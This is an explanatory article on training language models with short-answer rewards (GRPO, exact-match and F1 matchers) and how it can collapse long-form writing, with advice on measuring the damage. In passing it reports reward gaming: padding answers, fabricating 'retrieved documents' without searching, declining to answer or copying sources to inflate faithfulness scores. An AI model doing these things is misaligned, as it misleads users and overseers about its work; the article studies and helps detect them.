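# Training language models on short-answer rewards: what happens to long-form writing

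## What a short-answer reward measures and what it leaves out

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving each output a numerical score, called a reward, and making high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text. People can provide the scores by comparing responses, but this is slow and expensive. When a question has a short known answer, such as a number, a name or a date, a program can score the response more cheaply by comparing the model's final answer with the reference answer. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and it has driven much of the recent progress in mathematical reasoning.

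Users often want longer text, such as an explanation of a few sentences, a summary or a research report of several pages. Training on short answers might improve long-form writing, leave it unchanged or make it worse, and experiments have had mixed results. The effect depends a lot on exactly what the program rewards.

### One question, one training step

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, trained models to keep to a text supplied in the prompt. In one example from their system, CANOE, the prompt contains a passage and a question asking for Super Mario's country of origin. The model being trained, called the policy, randomly samples several responses, called rollouts. A program extracts the final answer from each rollout, compares it with the reference answer, "Japan", and returns a reward. The training algorithm then changes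 the model's weights to make the better-scoring rollouts more probable. Si and colleagues used 10,000 questions, with seven rollouts for each.

A common algorithm for the last step is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods train a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the average reward of all the rollouts to the same question instead. It maximises

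$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J_1+\dots+J_G}{G}\right],\qquad J_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big\{L_{i,t}-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{KL}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{ref}]\Big\}$$

where $J_i$ is the contribution of rollout $i$, and $L_{i,t}$, the part of it that comes from the reward at token $t$, is

$$L_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_{i,t},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_{i,t}\big)$$

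with

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})},\qquad \hat A_{i,t}=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

- $q$ is a question from the training set, and $o_1,\dots,o_G$ are the $G$ rollouts that a recent copy of the policy, $\pi_{\theta_{old}}$, wrote in response. $|o_i|$ is the length of rollout $i$ in tokens (words or pieces of words). The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over questions and rollouts.
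- $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with its current weights $\theta$. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ compares the probability it gives to token $t$ with the probability the recent copy gave.
- $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$. The advantage $\hat A_{i,t}$ is the number of standard deviations by which that reward lies above or below the group's mean. Every token of a rollout has the same advantage.
- The clip function holds $\rho_{i,t}$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. Once a token from a good rollout has become $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely as before, a further rise brings no gain in that round, and the same holds in reverse for tokens from bad rollouts. Si and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2.
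- $\mathbb{D}_{KL}$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model $\pi_{ref}$, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving. For each token the algorithm estimates the divergence as $u-\log u-1$, where $u$ is the token's probability under $\pi_{ref}$ divided by its probability under $\pi_\theta$. The estimate is zero where the two models agree and positive elsewhere.

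DeepSeek's team sampled 64 rollouts per question and set the penalty coefficient $\beta$ to 0.04. Some later recipes drop the penalty, including *AgentMath* (2025), which does so to let the model explore more freely.

If all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. What GRPO reinforces therefore depends on which differences between rollouts change the reward that the matching program assigns.

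### The choice of matcher

Exact match gives 1 if the final answer equals the reference and 0 otherwise. Programs usually remove capitals and punctuation first, as *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) specifies, so "japan." still counts. Answer inclusion, which some papers call cover exact match, gives 1 if the reference occurs anywhere in the answer. Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit. It combines precision $P$, the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, with recall $R$, the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer:

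$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Si and colleagues give two correct answers to the Mario question, "Japan" and "Super Mario originated from Japan." The second has five words, of which only "Japan" is in the reference, so $P=1/5$, $R=1$ and $F_1=1/3$. The table shows both answers in a group of four with two wrong answers invented for illustration. Each cell gives the reward, then the resulting advantage.

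| Final answer | Exact match | Answer inclusion | Word-overlap F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1 (+1.73) | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+1.63) |
| Super Mario originated from Japan. | 0 (−0.58) | 1 (+1.00) | 0.33 (0.00) |
| Italy | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−0.82) |
| United States | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−0.82) |

Under exact match, the true sentence has the same negative advantage as "Italy", and the update makes both less likely. Under inclusion, it scores the same as the bare word. Under F1, its score equals the group's mean, so its advantage is zero. If no answer in the group had been plain "Japan", the sentence would have scored highest under F1, with an advantage of +1.73. So F1 reinforces a sentence only until a shorter correct answer appears in the group. Against a one-word reference, an answer of $n$ words that contains it has an F1 score of $2/(n+1)$, which is 0.5 for three words, just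 under 0.1 for twenty and about 0.02 for a hundred. *DeepResearcher* (Zheng et al., 2025) used F1 to train its search agent because its reference answers were short, and noted that long answers might need a more sophisticated reward.

The gap between matchers can be enormous on real output. Si and colleagues tested Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on questions whose answers stood in the supplied passage. It scored 0.8% by exact match and 61.4% by inclusion. After their training the figures were 87.8% and 88.5%. Exact match thus rose by 87 points and inclusion by 27, and the 60 points between them reflect the removal of surrounding words more than any new ability to find the answer. (Part of that removal is the scorer's doing: for the trained model it read only a field reserved for the short answer.)

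Inclusion has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't penalise extra words. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher*, trained models to answer questions with a search engine and found that inclusion led to long responses that surrounded the right answer with irrelevant material. In preliminary runs for *ZeroSearch* (2025), another method for training search agents, the policy also drifted towards overlong answers that were more likely to contain the correct one. That paper calls its matcher "exact match", but longer answers could only have earned more reward under something like inclusion. *ZeroSearch* addressed the problem by using F1 instead.

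It is unsettled which matcher trains the best short-answer model. Song and colleagues' model averaged 60.6% after training with F1, 59.5% with inclusion and 39.7% with exact match, all measured by inclusion on three benchmarks. The comparison is not quite clean, because the exact-match and inclusion rewards were either +1 or −1, while the F1 reward ranged from 0 to 1. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, found the reverse on seven benchmarks: 42.2% with exact match against 39.1% with F1. Their F1 runs collapsed because the policy stopped giving answers. Missing and wrong answers both scored zero, and nothing else in the reward penalized missing answers. When they subtracted 0.1 for a missing answer and 0.1 for a missing search, the F1 model reached 42.9%.

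Other recipes also reward formatting. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) includes a version of F1 in which a well-formatted response earns 0.1 even if it shares no words with the reference answer. This gives the policy a reward to learn from before it can answer correctly, but it adds no credit for a fuller answer.

### The reasoning and the answer

In a rollout, the model usually writes its reasoning first, often between start and end markers, and then writes an answer in a separate field. The user may see only the answer. The matcher also checks only the answer, but the update changes the probability of every token in the rollout, including the reasoning.

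The response length recorded in a training log can rise even when the final answers stay at three words or get shorter. Song and colleagues report that an F1 reward produced longer responses than an exact-match reward. Their format rule allows only a short final answer in the answer field and deducts 2 points for violations, so the extra length must be mostly in the reasoning and search queries.

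Xu and colleagues measured answer length and reasoning separately. In the stable early phase of training, answers averaged 2.85 units of length under F1 and 2.42 under exact match. In other runs, where the prompt required written reasoning before each action, the number of reasoning blocks surged and accuracy collapsed. In the ten steps before the collapse, the number of reasoning blocks had a correlation of 0.43 with reward, compared with about zero in a stable run. They did not show reasoning growing and answers shrinking in the same run. Still, if the concern is what users will read, the answer field is the part to measure. Both of their prompt templates include an instruction to answer without detailed explanation or illustration, which partly explains why the answers were short.

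### Verifiers and reward models

A verifier need not compare strings. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, write its reward as

$$r_{ver}(x,y)=\mathbf{1}[\mathrm{ans}(y)\equiv a(x)],$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\mathrm{ans}(y)$ the final answer extracted from it and $a(x)$ the reference. The sign $\equiv$ stands for equivalence, which a rule can decide for mathematical expressions. For questions from many fields they used a small language model as the verifier. It gave 1 for a match, 0 for a mismatch and −0.5 when it could find no final answer.

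Unlike a verifier, a reward model gives the whole response a score $r_\phi(x,y)$ without a reference answer. It is trained on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other, so its score can reflect clarity, completeness and tone, which a verifier doesn't measure. But the score is a learned estimate of human preference, and training can favor responses that it overrates. A third option is a judging model that applies a rubric, or list of criteria. GRPO can use a reward from any of these sources, and the DeepSeekMath experiments used a trained reward model.

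### Reward over-optimisation

Reward over-optimisation means continuing to raise the measured reward after the result the trainer wanted has stopped improving or started to get worse. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Researchers often saw it with reward models but seldom measured it, because measuring it requires many human judgements.

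Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got round the cost by replacing the humans. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard and let it label 100,000 pairs of responses. On those labels they trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised policies against the proxies while recording the gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

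$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the one in GRPO). Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and every step beyond it loses ground. Larger reward models and more preference data gave higher gold scores. A KL penalty did not raise the gold score attainable at a given distance. It only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

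The curve has held up in other conditions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits it to methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) analyzes how far a policy can safely move given the data behind its reward model. It finds that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of preference comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further movement risks fitting the reward model's errors, so each additional unit of safe movement requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons. The paper's experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, fit the formula closely.

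### Gaming, no transfer and collateral loss

Si and colleagues say that training on short answers alone over-optimises short-form generation, using the term more loosely than Gao does. Gao's experiments compare proxy and gold scores for the same responses to the same kind of prompt. In Si's case, the damage appears on a different task from the one being trained, and the short answers may still be improving. It is useful to distinguish three outcomes, because they call for different fixes.

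In reward gaming, the reward on the training task goes up but the ability it is meant to measure does not improve. For example, a model might pad its answer until it contains the reference answer. In another case, Song and colleagues found that their model sometimes wrote its own "retrieved documents" without querying the search engine. The fix is a better reward for the same task.

No transfer means that the training task improves and other output stays the same. Yin and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 mathematics problems with a rule verifier. Its score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 71.6% to 79.8%. Reasoning errors fell by 7 points, so the gain did not come only from better formatting. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of science questions, the model scored 43.4% both before and after training. Neither test involves long-form writing, but a lack of transfer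 to it would show the same pattern. Transfer also depends on the target task, since the same run raised a programming score from 58.5% to 82.9%. When a gain doesn't transfer, performance on the other task is no worse than before, and the trainer can add training for it.

Collateral loss occurs when the training task improves and other output gets worse, as when Si and colleagues' models began to copy fragments of the source where the task called for full sentences. Exact match gives no reward to a correct answer written as a full sentence, but replacing it with a perfect verifier would not remove the problem. Even if the verifier accepted every correct answer in any wording and rejected every false one, "Japan" and "Super Mario originated from Japan." would earn the same reward, so nothing in the reward would preserve the full sentence. If terse rollouts are right slightly more often, perhaps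 because they leave less room for error, training will push the model toward terse answers.

The larger gap is that no training question asks for a summary. The expectation in the GRPO formula runs over the training set, so two policies that answer the training questions identically have the same value of $\mathcal{J}$, even if one writes good summaries and the other writes fragments. The same weights produce both short answers and summaries, so an update that improves the short answers can make the summaries worse, even if the verifier grades every answer correctly. The KL penalty protects the summaries only indirectly, because the algorithm computes it on rollouts for the same short questions.

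## How training on short answers alone can stop a model writing long ones

In CANOE, a training method from Si and colleagues, the model writes both a short answer and a full-sentence one, and both can earn reward. For comparison, they also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on the same 10,000 questions using ordinary GRPO with no reward for long answers. The model got much better at short answers but nearly stopped writing long ones.

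### The plain-GRPO run

The training questions came from Wikidata, a public database of facts such as "Super Mario, country of origin, Japan". OpenAI's GPT-4o turned the facts into passages and questions, and the last item of each fact served as the reference answer. For half of the questions, Si and colleagues built the passage around a false answer, so that the model being trained had to read the passage rather than rely on memory. Other questions required the model to combine up to four facts or to find the relevant passage among several. Every reference answer was the name of something, and no question called for a full sentence.

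They then tested the model on short-answer benchmarks and on three long-form tasks: summarising 1,000 BBC articles, simplifying 1,000 texts, and answering 600 questions that typically need two or three sentences. The table also includes a model they trained on the same data by supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating given answers. Its averages are calculated from the scores they list for each benchmark.

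| Measure (out of 100) | Before training | After plain GRPO | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers, exact match | 36.3 | 60.5 | 43.2 |
| Short answers, inclusion | 51.9 | 66.6 | 52.0 |
| Long-form quality | 64.3 | 23.5 | not reported |
| Long-form faithfulness | 66.6 | no valid score | 63.9 |

Inclusion rose by 14.7 points, so plain GRPO made the model better at finding answers. Exact match rose by 24.2 points, and the extra 9.5 came from the model dropping the words around the answer. The run is a case of collateral loss rather than reward gaming because the ability the reward was meant to measure improved.

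GPT-4o produced the quality score by rating each long answer from 1 to 5 on readability and coherence. Si and colleagues report the averages out of 100 but don't say how they converted them. If each rating point is worth 20, the average rating fell from 3.2 to 1.2, and at least four in five answers received the lowest rating. The faithfulness score became meaningless because the checker could not handle the model's fragments.

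The supervised model still had a valid faithfulness score, only 2.7 points lower than before training. Short reference answers in the data are therefore not enough to cause the collapse. (Without a quality score for that model, milder damage remains possible.)

The paper prints three of the plain-GRPO model's answers to long-form tasks. Asked to summarize an article about friends who rescued a struggling comedy venue, the model wrote "Comedy clubs". Asked for the type and definition of a dance, it wrote "Ballet", which gives the type but no definition. Asked to simplify a passage about the first Pokémon games, it wrote "Pocket Monsters Red and Green".

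Si and colleagues describe the pattern as copying spans of text from the source. The Pokémon answer doesn't quite fit, since the passage has "Pokémon Red and Green" and never uses the words "Pocket Monsters". But all three answers are names or short noun phrases, like the reference answers in training.

### How exact match rewards brevity

Suppose the model produces seven rollouts for the Super Mario question and every one identifies the right country. Three have "Japan" in the answer field, and four have "Super Mario originated from Japan." Exact match gives 1 to each bare name and 0 to each sentence. The mean reward is 3/7 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{(3/7)(4/7)}\approx 0.495$, so the advantages are

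$$\hat A_{\text{name}}=\frac{1-3/7}{0.495}\approx +1.15,\qquad \hat A_{\text{sentence}}=\frac{0-3/7}{0.495}\approx -0.87.$$

All seven rollouts are equally right about Mario, so the whole difference comes from the form of the answer. The update makes the answer more likely to start with "Japan" and to end there, and less likely to start with "Super".

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula for the advantages when $k$ of $N$ rollouts earn 1 and the rest earn 0. Each success gets $\sqrt{(N-k)/k}$ and each failure gets $-\sqrt{k/(N-k)}$. We can use this formula to calculate how the advantages in the Mario question change as sentences become rarer.

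| Bare names among seven rollouts | Advantage of each bare name | Advantage of each sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.45 | −0.41 |
| 3 | +1.15 | −0.87 |
| 6 | +0.41 | −2.45 |
| 7 | 0 | none left |

The last remaining sentence gets nearly three times the penalty that each sentence got when there were four. Once all seven rollouts give only the name, the advantages are zero and the pressure to shorten answers stops, but nothing in the reward would bring sentences back.

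Such groups are probably common in practice. On FiQA, a benchmark whose passages contain the answers, Si and colleagues found that the untrained Llama model included the right answer 59.3% of the time and matched it exactly 11.4% of the time. So about four in five of its correct answers had extra words, even though the test prompt asked for "just a few words".

A verifier that accepted both forms would have given all seven rollouts the same reward, so the model would have learned nothing from the question. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sampled eight responses to each problem in two reasoning datasets. All eight received the same reward for 53% of the problems in one dataset and 73% in the other. Under exact match, a question that the model always answers correctly can still produce a strong update based only on differences in wording.

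### Why the habit can spread to requests for prose

Training questions have different answers, so an update that favours "Japan" for the Mario question does little for a question about a composer or a football club. But the updates for almost all the questions also favour a bare name followed by the end of the answer. Over thousands of questions, these small changes can add up to a general habit of stopping after a short answer.

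The prompts also do little to confine the habit to questions. In the plain-GRPO run, each input was a passage followed by an instruction. A summary request has the same layout, with an article in place of the passage, and differs mainly in its last line. During training, a bare name earned the reward whatever that line said. The original model could distinguish a question from a summary request, but the reward did not depend on keeping that distinction. This explanation is an inference from how the update works, since Si and colleagues did not examine the model's internal representations.

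Fatemi and colleagues offer some evidence that shorter responses can carry over well beyond the training questions. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on only eight mathematics problems, using PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO. They then tested it on 3,018 multiple-choice science and engineering questions. The average response shrank from 2,597 tokens to 821, and accuracy rose from 40.6% to 53.1%. A 7-billion-parameter model changed in the same way, with its average response shrinking from 1,093 tokens to 701.

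The shortened text in that experiment was reasoning, and all the test questions had checkable answers. The experiment therefore shows that brevity can spread between subjects, but not whether it spreads from answering questions to writing summaries. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), another habit, caution, was learned on short questions and carried over to long answers.

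### GRPO's own effects on length

GRPO can change the length of responses even when the reward doesn't depend on length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, trace this to the factor $1/|o_i|$ in the objective, which divides each rollout's contribution by its length. Training therefore raises the probability of each token more when a correct rollout is short, and lowers it less when a wrong rollout is long. The policy drifts towards short correct responses and long wrong ones. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, removes this division and the division by the standard deviation of rewards, and it stopped wrong responses from growing steadily longer.

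This effect is too small to explain "Comedy clubs", because the length $|o_i|$ includes the reasoning. If each Mario rollout has 100 tokens of reasoning followed by one token for "Japan" or six for the sentence, the divisors are 101 and 106. Dividing by length then changes a token's relative weight by about 5%, whereas exact match determines whether the token gets a positive or negative advantage.

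Fatemi and colleagues think this account of the length factor is incomplete, because a longer response also adds more terms to the sum that GRPO divides. They look at the token that ends a response. When the advantage is positive, making that token more likely improves the objective, so the policy learns to stop where the response stopped, which for "Japan" is right after the name. A negative advantage means the objective improves when that token becomes less likely, so the policy learns to continue. They also show that when two correct responses have equal advantage and their first tokens are about equally likely, the shorter one generally gets stronger reinforcement.

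Some implementations average over all the tokens in a group instead of averaging within each rollout first. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) shows that this makes the direction of the update depend on length. When each rollout has equal weight, the positive and negative advantages in a group cancel. In the Mario group, three times 1.15 equals four times 0.87, apart from rounding. Averaging over tokens multiplies the positive side by the average length of the successful rollouts and the negative side by the average length of the failures. If exact match fails the sentences and they are longer than the names, the push away from sentences is stronger than the push towards names.

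Researchers disagree about how much any of this matters in ordinary GRPO. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) predicts shorter responses when accuracy is high and longer ones when it is low, but describes the effect in GRPO as minor because the positive and negative contributions roughly balance. It reports a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that computes one probability ratio for the whole response.

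Mu and colleagues trained some models only on correct responses and others only on wrong ones. When they limited test responses to 8,192 tokens, their 7-billion-parameter model lost 3.9 points on a mathematics competition after training on wrong responses, compared with 1.3 points after training on correct ones. Longer responses after training on wrong answers would produce this gap, although Mu and colleagues interpret it as a difference in how well the models fit the training data.

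Responses can also become very short when the model earns no reward at all. Fatemi and colleagues ran GRPO on four olympiad problems that their 1.5-billion-parameter model never solved. Every advantage was zero, so only the KL penalty changed the weights, and the model was soon writing fewer than 80 tokens per response. They suggest that shorter responses incurred a smaller penalty. If responses collapse in length during training on a small set of very hard questions, the matcher may therefore not be the cause.

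### When a word-overlap reward leads to no answer

Rewarding word-overlap F1 instead of exact match gives a correct sentence some credit, but it also led the search agents of Xu and colleagues to stop answering. As the overall score fell, the share of questions the agents answered dropped sharply. Their accuracy on the questions they did answer stayed fairly stable, so they had not become much worse at finding answers.

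The collapse can't be due only to missing and wrong answers both scoring zero, which is the cause Xu and colleagues give. Exact match also scores both zero, yet their exact-match runs did not collapse in this way. The choice of algorithm can't explain the difference either, because they used PPO for both rewards.

The collapse also lowered the score that training was meant to raise. On the 7-billion-parameter model, training with F1 gave an average F1 of 47.1%, compared with 49.6% after training with exact match. With the penalties for omitting a search or an answer, average F1 rose to 52.5%, and a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 35.0% to 40.0%. The penalties encourage the model to give an answer, but not a longer one. Anyone using F1 should therefore log the share of prompts that receive an answer as well as the average answer length, because the average over the remaining answers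 can look normal even when other prompts get none.

### Training effect, prompt effect or lost ability

The plain-GRPO run shows a large effect, but it is a single comparison on one model. Si and colleagues also trained Qwen models with their full method, but did not repeat the ablation on them. They ran each test twice and averaged the scores, which reduces noise from sampling responses but doesn't show how much the result would vary between training runs. They give no error bars. A fall of 41 points is hard to attribute to noise, though its exact size could easily differ in another run.

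A more serious problem with the comparison is that the two methods used different system prompts as well as different rewards. The plain-GRPO prompt contained instructions to reason and then give "a concise response that directly answers the question". The prompt for the full method contained instructions to give both a long answer in complete sentences and a short one.

The comparison with the untrained model may have a similar flaw. Si and colleagues tested untrained models with ordinary task prompts and their full method with its training prompt. They don't specify the system prompt for the plain-GRPO model's long-form tests. If they kept the training prompt, it included an instruction to be concise when the model wrote "Comedy clubs", and that instruction may have caused some of the drop in quality. Running the untrained Llama model with the same prompt would separate the effect of the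 prompt from the effect of training. The prompt probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since a concise summary is still normally a full sentence.

The strength of the KL penalty in the ablation is also unclear. Si and colleagues report only one set of training settings, with a KL coefficient of 0.04. They probably used the same settings for the ablation, but they do not say so.

A coefficient of 0.04 would in any case have offered little protection. Suppose the untrained model starts its answer with "Japan" three times in seven and the trained model does so 99 times in 100. The KL divergence at that token is

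$$0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{3/7}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{4/7}\approx 0.79,$$

so the penalty is about 0.03, and averaging over the rollout's tokens makes it smaller still. The gap in advantage between the bare name and the sentence is 2.02. Liu and colleagues drop the penalty altogether, partly because a rule-based verifier remains accurate however far the policy moves. That is a good argument about the training questions, but it doesn't cover the summaries, which the verifier never sees.

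Si and colleagues write that models trained this way "lose their ability to generate long-form responses", but they did not test whether the ability was gone. The model may have acquired a new default that a clear request for three full sentences would override. The system prompt still included a request for written reasoning before the answer, so the model may have continued to write prose in its reasoning, but the printed examples show only the final answers. A better prompt might be enough to change a default, whereas restoring a lost ability would need more training.

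### Results from other answer formats

No one seems to have directly replicated the ablation. In the closest experiment, *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions, one with multiple-choice questions and the other with questions that needed a short text answer. They tested both on multiple choice, short text and ranked lists of possible answers. The lists usually had two to five items, so they are longer than a single answer but are not prose. Their results table also includes AlphaMed, an existing medical model that its developers trained from the same starting model with multiple-choice rewards. A judging model scored the short-text and list answers.

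| Model | Multiple choice (%) | Short text (%) | Ranked list (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.4 | 43.2 | 40.0 |
| Trained on short text | 36.8 | 25.2 | 3.6 |
| Trained on multiple choice | 39.3 | 46.3 | 40.1 |
| AlphaMed (multiple choice) | 40.5 | 9.5 | 19.3 |

Training on short text reduced the model's accuracy on lists almost to zero. This looks like a replication, although the training itself may have gone wrong, because the model also got worse at short text, the format it had trained on, whereas the Llama model in the plain-GRPO run got better at it. Before training, only 7.9% of the model's short-text answers matched the reference exactly, so a reward based on exact matches would have had few successes to reinforce.

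The model that Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained on multiple choice is a counterexample. Its answers in training were even shorter, since each was just one of the given options, yet its list accuracy did not fall and its short-text accuracy rose by 3 points. Perhaps the model learned to give such answers only when the prompt includes options. AlphaMed makes that explanation doubtful, because it also learned from multiple choice, on the same training questions, but did much worse on both other formats. The outcome evidently depends on details of the training recipe as well as on the length of the rewarded answer.

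Training on long answers can also make a model keep writing them when asked for something else. When Taveekitworachai and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to teach the starting model to write ranked lists, it kept writing lists even when the prompt asked for another format, and its short-text accuracy fell to 1.2%. Supervised fine-tuning on short text did not have this effect, and list accuracy rose from 40.0% to 51.2%. This result, together with that of the supervised model in the CANOE experiments, suggests that training on short answers is not harmful in itself. However, the supervised examples used by Taveekitworachai and colleagues also contained full reasoning from a larger model, which may have helped.

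AlphaMed also provides a small test of whether prompting can restore a lost format. When Taveekitworachai and colleagues added an instruction to reason step by step, AlphaMed's short-text accuracy rose from 9.5% to 24.5%, but the starting model reached 43.4% with the same instruction. AlphaMed's list accuracy rose by less than 2 points.

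## How to test whether long-form writing has suffered

A short-answer training run scores only short answers, so its log can't show whether the model still writes well. Testing this requires comparing the model's writing before and after training, using prompts that call for full sentences. The comparison needs several measures, because each of the common ones can rise while the writing gets worse.

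### Setting up the comparison

1. Save the starting model's outputs before training and reuse them in every comparison. When Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, generated their starting models' answers in two separate passes, some scores differed by up to 2.7 points, although nothing had been trained in between.
2. Choose long-form prompts unlike the training prompts, and remove any that share a question or source document with them. Pham and colleagues trained on two sets of questions and tested on five. On two of the unseen sets, Qwen models trained with a standard recipe declined to answer 44–76% of the questions, compared with at most 28% on the other three sets.
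3. Fix the system prompt. Give both models the same neutral prompt, then run both again with the training prompt. The four sets of outputs separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of training. A further run that asks for three full sentences shows whether the model can still write them on request.
4. Score several checkpoints, including early ones. After one pass through its mathematics problems, a model that Yin and colleagues trained had a win rate of 3.0% on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, against 4.3% before training. After five passes the figure was 27.2%. Damage can also come early: one of Pham's models had shortened its answers drastically by a quarter of the way through training.
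5. Read a sample by hand. Put the two models' answers side by side without labels, and include the shortest answers and those with the highest automatic scores. One of Pham's Llama models scored 99.8% for faithfulness, and its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." Ten minutes of reading would have exposed it.

Pham and colleagues rewarded faithfulness in long answers rather than correctness in short ones, but their runs still show how a damaged model scores on each measure.

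### Grounding checkers

A grounding checker estimates whether a source text supports a sentence. MiniCheck, a family of small models built for this purpose, takes a passage and a sentence and returns a probability of support. Pham and colleagues count a sentence as supported if the probability is at least 0.5. They split long passages into chunks and use the highest probability from any chunk. For an answer with $n$ sentences $y_1,\dots,y_n$ and source passages $P$, the faithfulness score is

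$$R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[g(y_s,P)\ge 0.5],$$

where $g$ is the checker's probability. Si and colleagues use MiniCheck more strictly, so that one unsupported statement fails the whole response. This makes length expensive. If each sentence independently has a 95% chance of support, a one-sentence answer passes 95% of the time and a ten-sentence answer only 60%.

A two-word answer such as "Comedy clubs" makes no claim, so the checker has nothing to refute. The checker still scores it, and scores tend to be higher for text that resembles the source. Pham and colleagues took sentences that their starting models had written in their own words and sorted them by similarity to the source passages. The checker accepted 74.8% of the least similar third and 91.4% of the most similar third.

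Copying whole sentences is even safer. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need long answers, the checker rejected 15.3% of the sentences the untrained Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself and 4.2% of those it copied. Human labels on another dataset show a similar gap, with errors in 12.2% of original sentences and 1.9% of copied ones. The checker's higher scores for copied sentences are therefore justified, but a model can raise its score by copying more without getting better at writing from a source. It can also raise its score by declining to answer. One model that declined 64.5% of the ASQA questions scored 92.0%, compared with 87.1% before training.

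### Claim-by-claim factuality scores

FActScore and VeriScore measure factuality, meaning agreement with the world rather than with a supplied text. Both use a language model to split a response into small claims, retrieve evidence for each claim and decide whether the evidence supports it. VeriScore keeps only verifiable claims and gets its evidence from Google Search instead of Wikipedia. If a response has $T$ claims and the evidence supports $F$ of them, its precision is $F/T$.

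A response with one true claim and no false ones has a precision of 100%, the same as a response with fifty. VeriScore therefore adds a recall score, $F/K$, where $F$ is the number of true claims in the response and $K$ is the median number of claims extracted per response in the dataset. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) object that $K$ is a poor estimate of how many claims a full answer needs and that this recall can exceed 1. They report $F$ itself as the level of detail. In training, they use a smoothed precision, $F/(T+1)$, where $T$ is the total number of claims. This gives 0.5 for one true claim and 0.98 for fifty.

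A model can still score well on both precision and detail by making true statements that don't answer the question. Asked who Leon Wildes is, one of Chen's early models replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. In a later experiment, Chen and colleagues rewarded precision and detail together. The resulting model would have passed a test of factuality alone, since average precision rose from 45.0% to 74.5% and the number of supported claims per response rose from 23.5 to 38.3. But a GPT-4o judge preferred its responses to the starting model's only 36.9% of the time.

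Time and money limit how often anyone can run these scores. The original VeriScore program took about two minutes per response. Chen and colleagues cut that to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel, and they cite an estimate that human checking costs about $4 per response.

### Answer inclusion and coverage

Inclusion, which checks whether a response contains the reference answer, favours longer responses because they are more likely to contain it. It also gives full marks to a one-word answer such as "Japan", so scores on short questions can improve while the model loses the ability to write sentences.

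On long-form questions with several reference answers, inclusion works better as a test for lost content. ASQA's standard score is the share of reference answers found in the long response, although papers often label it "exact match". For one of Pham's models, this score fell from 45.5% to 27.6% when the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14.

If full reference answers exist, a judging model can split each one into key points and count how many the response conveys. Pham and colleagues checked this measure with a separate model trained to recognise whether one text implies another, and the two models agreed on 90.7% of the key points. But the measure doesn't penalise errors or padding, so a model could score well by copying the whole source.

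### Model judges

The GPT-4o quality score that Si and colleagues used detected the collapse into fragments. But it measures only readability and coherence, so a fluent sentence that omits most of the answer could still score well.

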